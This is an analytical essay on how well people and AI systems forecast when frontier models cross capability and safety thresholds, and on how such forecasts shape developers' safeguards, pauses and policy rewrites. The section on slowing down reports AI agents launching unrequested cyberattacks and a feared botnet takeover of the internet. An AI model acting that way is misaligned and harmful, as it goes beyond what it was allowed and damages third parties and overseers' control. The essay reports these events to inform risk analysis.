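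The respondents were not sceptical about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10 per cent.

Metaculus asked its users the same CBRN question in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. The page shows a forecast of 10 per cent, but not when it was made or how the question resolved. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 10 per cent in January 2025 would have been badly wrong. By June, the same figure could have reflected a sensible expectation that OpenAI would never again report a score on a scale it had abandoned.

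Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had done "fine" on OpenAI's risk levels. She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had greatly underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies.

### Turning a trend into a distribution

Benchmarks measure some of the same abilities as thresholds do, and they produce new results far more often. The survey included questions about five benchmarks.

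| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

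These forecasts are good on the whole, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath owes a lot to the survey's timing. OpenAI announced a score of 24 per cent for its o3 model while the survey was open. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that score exceeded the median year-end forecast of people who answered before the announcement.

Some of the error on Cybench came from an outdated starting point. The organizers told respondents that the best score was 35 per cent, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Progress on a test with a maximum score is easier to compare in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because gains get harder to make near the top. The forecast rise from 35 to 62 per cent is 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45 per cent leads to 71 per cent, so the outdated score could account for about 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast was too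 low. Cotra's revenue forecast had the same problem. She expected revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. The true starting figure was probably about $6.4 billion, from which her growth rate would have given $24 billion.

A survey produces a spread of answers, but the spread shows how much people disagree, which can be much less than how unsure each of them is. Statistical extrapolation gets its distribution from the data instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study with researchers from the evaluation company Apollo Research, compared six ways of doing this on 38 older models. They chose a method with two steps:

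1. Fit a line that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from the Elo rating.

A future date then gives a predicted rating, which gives a predicted score. The distribution of predicted scores comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the list of models, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line and curve to each sample. If 10 per cent of the fits predict a score below 70, 70 is the 10th percentile.

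Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and simple agents without special tuning would score 54 per cent. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. That score doesn't test the forecast for simple agents. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their data didn't reflect recent gains from letting models think for longer.

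The benchmark itself may explain the gap. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark's problems are flawed. If 7 per cent are unsolvable, an agent that solves 87 per cent of the sound problems scores 0.93 × 87, or 81 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that flaws alone held scores down, but it found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87 per cent of the problems, the same share forecast for a single agent.

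A more serious weakness of bootstrapping is that it measures only how much the fitted line depends on which models happen to be in the data. If the trend changes, no sample of older models will show it, so the interval is usually too narrow.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model's horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by December. Cotra judged that progress might have sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

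In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that she thought her forecast was out of date within a month. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take 4.4 doublings in a year, up from 2.3 in her original median forecast. The estimate that changed her mind was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Her revision is an informed impression, and METR may be unable to measure horizons that long by December.

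The AI Futures Project uses a computer simulation that draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates when the milestone would arrive, and repeats this many times. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given date is the share of runs that reach it by then. In a simplified example, the horizon is 5 hours today, and automating a job requires somewhere between 160 hours (about a working month) and 2,000 (about a working year). If the horizon doubles every three months and 160 hours is enough, the milestone arrives after 5 doublings, in 15 months. If it doubles every six months and the job needs 2,000 hours, it takes 8.6 doublings, or 52 months. A simulation can include a change in the trend, but only if somebody decides how likely the change is.

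The group's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's had moved later by early 2026, then moved earlier again within three months. A long series of large revisions in one direction would be worrying, because others could predict the next one, but large revisions alone aren't a sign of poor forecasting. Neither fully automated coding nor AI that matches top experts exists yet, so nobody can judge how accurate the dates are.

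### Forecasts of harm

Some researchers have asked forecasters directly about the harm that might follow the crossing of a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

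The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI had passed certain tests by early 2026. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can find the fault in a failed virology experiment. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times the original estimate, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test.

Most of the experts expected models to gain the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the top team. Models had probably also gained a second ability in the study, answering long-form questions about making biological threats.

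The risk estimates themselves show how unlikely the experts thought this was. For a consistent forecaster,

0.3% = P × 1.5% + (1 − P) × r

where P is the chance that AI passes the test by early 2026 and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, P is at most 20 per cent. If r is 0.2 per cent, P is about 8 per cent. (A group's medians needn't obey the equation exactly.)

The experts' current risk estimate may not be 1.5 per cent, and the institute would have to ask them again to find out. Someone who expects an ability in 2033 but is asked to imagine it in 2026 may picture AI having advanced quickly in every respect. If o3 passed because the test was easier than the experts had assumed, the risk should rise by less.

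The results on safeguards are more encouraging. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. The institute then asked the experts to assume that AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer can provide only part of this protection, because screening depends on legislators and another industry. The estimates are also opinions about hypothetical safeguards, so they don't show how well any existing safeguard works.

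It will be a long time before anyone can tell which of these risk estimates is more accurate. A year without an epidemic is only 1.2 per cent more likely if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent than if it is 1.5 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 such years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Only the study's intermediate predictions, such as when o3 or a later model would pass the virology test, are therefore of much use for judging the experts' accuracy, and the dates they predicted were years too late.

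METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a smaller 2025 study, also with the institute, of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent.

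When METR asked the experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI had surpassed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent. The superforecasters had apparently doubted mainly that AI would get that good. The two groups still disagreed about the consequences, which the study measured by asking about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

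There were so few participants that one person changing their mind could noticeably move a median, and METR calls the results only suggestive. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by about 1.9 times, but this doesn't resolve the question either, because the estimate is below three and is based on a different measure.

### Who was too slow, and by how much

The most carefully scored forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, including four on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

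| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a joint probability for the four outcomes that is about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. The same fast trend in language models affected all four outcomes, so this ratio is not as strong as evidence as it would be if the questions were independent.

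The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the superforecasters didn't simply underrate new technology. The typical participant was also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. An AI company's forecast of when its models will cross its safety thresholds should also have to beat these formulas, and a regulator could check this with a spreadsheet.

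Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't help us decide whose views on catastrophe to trust.

In a later panel, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

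In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) collects many more such cases from the 18 months to October 2026. Measuring forecast errors in months makes them easier to compare with the time a developer needs to prepare its safeguards.

| Milestone | Who forecast it | Expected | Happened | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | End of 2026 | July 2026 or before | At least 5 months |
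| METR time horizon of 3 hours at 80% reliability | Most of the institute's panel | End of 2026 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Nearly full marks on FrontierMath | Todd | 2030 | September 2026 | More than 3 years |
| Matching top virologists at troubleshooting | Most biosecurity experts | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least 4½ years |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert | End of 2030 | End of 2025 | 5 years |
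| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years |

Todd also ranks the forecasters. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts were somewhat more accurate, and the heads of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon. He suggests that anyone who had read the executives' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, at least on AI. His judgment of the executives is more impressionistic, because interview remarks seldom include a probability or agreed criteria for deciding whether they came true.

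Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but not always. Cotra overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, and the survey's median and the Apollo extrapolation were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster change than occurred, although its revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in yearly revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP so far.

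The accurate forecasts all looked about a year ahead and extended a recent series of scores. Forecasters made their largest errors in predicting when AI would do something it had never come close to doing, such as solving a famous open problem or matching specialists in a laboratory science. Predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold is more like the second kind of forecast, because test scores are only a proxy for the capability itself.

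Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard benchmark as a small step. That is a doubling, just like a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, and on a steady trend the two take about the same time.

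It is safer for developers to widen the distribution of outside forecasts towards early dates than to move every forecast earlier. Some correction seems justified, particularly for abilities with no trend to extrapolate. But nearly all of these errors come from a single period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who correct for their last mistake can make the opposite one. Cotra overestimated benchmarks in 2025, and by February 2026 she thought her new forecasts for software were much too low.

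### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make many of these forecasts themselves, and on ordinary questions they are about as good as the best people. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about future values of published data and about events that already have prices on prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

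The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions today. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares improving machines with human forecasts from a single point in time. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

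Another objection is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer the market questions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August against those prices. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so much of their rank might come from staying near the price. Most capability thresholds have no market price, so this kind of success may not carry over to forecasts about them.

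Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the result depends heavily on which bots are included. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

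AI systems seem to be worse at forecasting AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December, and it solved one in September. That miss alone is weak evidence of a problem, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. It is stronger evidence when combined with the many other errors in the same direction, though some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a real problem.

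They also told him that AI systems are weaker at conditional forecasts. The institute tested this about a year earlier and found the systems of the time significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" It is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect, then compare that with the forecast.

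Despite this weakness, the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to publish forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, in September. The dashboard publishes the median answer of the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it runs every week, and each model does its own web research and briefly explains its probabilities.

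AIRO covers biological, cyber and misalignment risks as well as general catastrophe. Its main question is how likely AI is to cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population.

| By the end of | AIRO, September 2026 | Human experts, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from the experts' answers. For 2050, the models' answers ranged from 1.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). The models probably share much of their training data, so the median of their answers is less informative than a median from four independent forecasters.

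The ForecastBench results don't show that a system can tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk. A few hundred questions about elections and share prices mostly test probabilities in the middle of the scale, and confusing two risks that small barely changes the Brier score.

AIRO also asks AI models to forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and then to estimate the risk if capabilities advance faster than they forecast. In September the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. Nobody can check the risk estimates for years, but the capability forecast resolves in March, and a new one follows every week. Within a year or two, those forecasts could show whether AI systems, too, still underestimate the pace of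 AI progress.

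## Do forecasts change what developers do?

A developer that expects to cross a threshold soon can finish its safeguards earlier, slow development, speed it up to stay ahead of rivals, or rewrite the threshold. It is hard to show that a forecast caused any of these responses, because the test results that lead people to forecast a crossing also give the developer reason to act without a forecast.

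### Preparing safeguards earlier

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned in the system card that its next model might well need the stronger safeguards its policy then called ASL-3, which dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in place, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

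OpenAI has a similar record. In June 2025 it warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology, and a month later it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level. In December it gave a similar warning about cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model, as High in that area.

All these warnings came true within three months, but they are weak evidence that the companies can forecast further ahead. Each company could see test results for its unreleased models, probably including early versions of the model it was warning about. Each also decided when to apply the safeguards, and so decided whether its own forecast had come true.

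The public warnings probably did little to bring the safeguards forward. Anthropic's safeguards relied on classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. The company had published a prototype weeks before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the warning can't have started that work. An earlier internal forecast may have. In a February 2026 post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic has an interest in making its policy look effective, but it also listed several of the policy's failures in the same post, which makes the claim easier to believe. If the claim is right, the threshold gave the company a reason to build the safeguards, and the company could judge from the expected crossing how soon it would need them.

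A developer's preparations for crossing a threshold don't change the crossing date much, so they don't make a forecast of that date much less accurate. They do make a forecast of harm less likely to come true, and they can make the developer more willing to announce a crossing. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a crossing if doing so would trigger very costly protections or a pause. A company that has already paid for the protections has less reason to avoid declaring a crossing.

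Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having crossed a threshold, and $10 million of safeguards would prevent a $100 million loss if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost only if that chance is at least 10 per cent, so the developer doesn't add them. If the developer had already spent $8 million on them, finishing them would cost $2 million and the cut-off would be 2 per cent. It would then finish the safeguards and probably announce them, and a forecasting question that depends on the announcement would resolve as yes, even though the model is the same.

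### Slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

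He therefore based his case for a slowdown partly on a forecast and partly on an attack that had already happened. The attack might have led him to call for a slowdown even if he had expected the next dangerous step to take three years.

Amodei's call for a slowdown did not visibly slow Anthropic at first. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's early-November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. In September, he committed it only to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

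On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

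*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving later models. These steps came a few weeks after Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

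Outsiders can't tell how much the training delay changed Anthropic's plans, because Anthropic has not published the schedule it had before the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway.

Delaying a model's release protects the public but doesn't change when the model crosses a capability threshold, because a model that exists has already crossed every threshold it will cross without further work. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons.

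### How far one developer can move the date

The AI Futures Project put the announced measures into its computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the model the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so by January its staff will presumably have better methods to use in the delayed run.

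Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model. The longer one Lifland considers, 60 to 90 days, comes from a law Amodei proposed. Lifland's estimates assume that a company follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
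| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for superintelligence and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two".

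All these figures come from related versions of a single model, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. The figures also describe broad milestones, and a delay may affect the timing of a particular company's next threshold crossing differently. The six-week delay could postpone that crossing by the full six weeks if the postponed model is the one that will cross the threshold, but it might do so by only a few days if the crossing depends on research that continues in the meantime.

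The difference matters for scoring. For the company in the earlier example, the chance of a crossing within 9 months was 21 per cent. Moving the whole distribution six weeks later lowers that chance to 16 per cent. Moving it only two and a half days later lowers the original 21 per cent by about a third of a percentage point, which is too small a change to detect in any realistic set of outcomes.

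The effect on the industry is smaller still. Let T₁ be the date on which the delaying company would have crossed, T₂ the date on which its fastest rival will, and d the delay. The industry's first crossing then comes at

min(T₁ + d, T₂)

If the company was three weeks ahead, a six-week delay moves the industry's date by three weeks, and the rival crosses first. If the rival was already ahead, the delay changes nothing. Averaged over everything that might happen, a short delay moves the industry's expected date by about

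d × P(the company would have been first)

If the company has a 40 per cent chance of being first to cross a threshold, postponing its crossing by 42 days delays the industry's first crossing by about 17 days, and postponing it by two and a half days delays the industry's by one day. Longer postponements have proportionally less effect because they give rivals more chances to overtake. These estimates assume that rivals keep to their plans. If rivals slow down in response, the effect could be much larger.

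Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that closeness also limits what one company can achieve by delaying. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier company statement, apparently Anthropic's, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

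Limits shared by all developers would avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers commit not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), until they can understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a simple version of the idea but think other limits would work better, partly because developers could game this one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, a forecast of an early crossing could lead to a delay that no rival in the same country could exploit.

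Some people publish forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, hoping to prompt action that delays it. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, and uses it to argue for a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If readers act on that argument, superintelligence should arrive later than forecast.

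Forecasters have begun to estimate how likely such a response is. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a panel that gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI (AI able to outperform top experts) by a year or more. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowing, and adding the panel's forecast to them makes the median 7 to 9 months later. This calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether the crossing is near or far. If people slow down because a crossing looks close, delays would fall mostly on the early dates, and the median would probably move by more.

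### Speeding up to stay ahead

A forecast that a capability will arrive soon can be partly self-fulfilling. If people hear that a valuable capability is two years away, investors pay for more chips, rivals start their own programmes, and each company becomes less cautious to avoid finishing second. The capability then arrives sooner than it would have if everyone had expected it to take ten years.

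Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this argument some support in 2023. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's remark was made in passing, did not concern a dated forecast, and came from someone competing to build advanced AI. Still, he was in a position to know why OpenAI began, and by his account a warning had attracted both funding and a new competitor.

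Mowshowitz (2026) supports the version about rivals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces other companies to race too. Anthropic hopes that by leading it can pull competitors towards better safety practices, but Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Both describe the effect of a competitor's actual progress, but a credible forecast of that progress could have the same effect earlier.

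AI companies' forecasts may matter more than anyone else's, because these companies order computing power long before they use it. One topic in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* was whether Anthropic is investing too little in compute given how soon it expects very powerful AI. The question rests on the assumption that a company with a short forecast should buy more chips, which would help its models cross safety thresholds sooner.

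Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how a forecast might reach investors. The company announced in its filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, and its shares began trading nine days later. The initial public offering, which Ortutay calls the largest on record, raised $81 billion. Some buyers may have paid more because they expected AI to speed up its own development. But Anthropic presented that possibility as a risk, and buyers could also see its sales, so the timing doesn't show how much of the money came from the forecast.

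The main reply is that hardware and commercial returns determine how fast AI advances, and forecasts only describe it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong essay opposing a pause, argues that the long-run improvement of computer chips and growing investment are the only two fundamental forces pushing AI forward. No forecast published this year will change the chips available this year, and investors need forecasts less when companies already earn as much as Anthropic does.

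However, wolajacy also writes that investment depends on "momentum, debt prices, and the general market mood", and that investors are easily scared. If bad news can drive them away, an exciting forecast can presumably attract them. The essay argues its case but doesn't measure how much investment forecasts attract.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. In the earlier example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year. If investors enlarge training compute once by a factor m, and everything else stays the same, they bring a crossing forward by

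ln m / ln 9 years

A 10 per cent increase in compute gains about 16 days, and a doubling gains almost four months. So a forecast that persuaded investors to pay for 10 per cent more compute could outweigh several times over the 2 or 3 days that Lifland attributes to the pretraining delay. It would not bring a crossing forward from ten years away to two. Data centres also take time to build, so the extra money could hardly affect a crossing expected next spring.

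The argument that forecasts are self-fulfilling was probably stronger when AI companies had almost nothing to sell, because investors then had to rely mostly on predictions. Revenue now seems to explain the pace of AI development better. Forecasts could still affect which risks a company takes to stay ahead. Williams and Freund explain that the second version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. A forecast about a competitor could therefore have weakened Anthropic's own commitments.

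### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also moved the strongest protections, such as security meant to stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

In its February post, Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case that others should act. For instance, its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, political support for regulation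 was weak. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections. RAND, a research organization, had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it was making the changes "before we reach these higher levels". This is fairly direct evidence that an expected crossing influenced a developer, because the company cited thresholds it had not yet reached to explain its timing. It doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid being bound by them, since a company that learns it can't keep a promise should say so before the promise is due.

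Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the revision. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't follow.

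Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Version 3.0 replaced it and the threshold above it with a single test, previously used for the higher one, of whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. Anyone who had forecast an early crossing of the "next research threshold" now needed a much larger advance to be right.

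When Anthropic dropped the pause in February, it no longer had to promise a delay near a threshold. This made an early crossing more likely and gave the company less to lose by announcing one. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a later version of the research threshold. The announcement fits the incentive Williams and Freund described, but the company was also under pressure to take a position because of METR's study and the stock-market filing, so the February change may have made no difference.

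Mowshowitz expects more threshold revisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written in August, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold "in a way that seems to be harmless", Anthropic or another leading developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects that if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, they will act as if it had crossed. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

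Anthropic's record fits both parts of his prediction. In July, the company narrowed its research threshold. In November, it declared the threshold met, even though it did not think its newest released model had met it. A forecaster who relies on the threshold's exact wording could be wrong in either direction, depending on how dangerous the company thinks its models are.

### What would show that a forecast made the difference?

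The cases above are a biased sample, because people write about the forecasts that came before a dramatic response. If a company received ten warnings about its models and ignored nine, outsiders would probably hear only about the tenth. To learn how often forecasts change what developers do, researchers would need to list forecasts before anyone knows how the developer will respond, so that the list includes those that lead to nothing.

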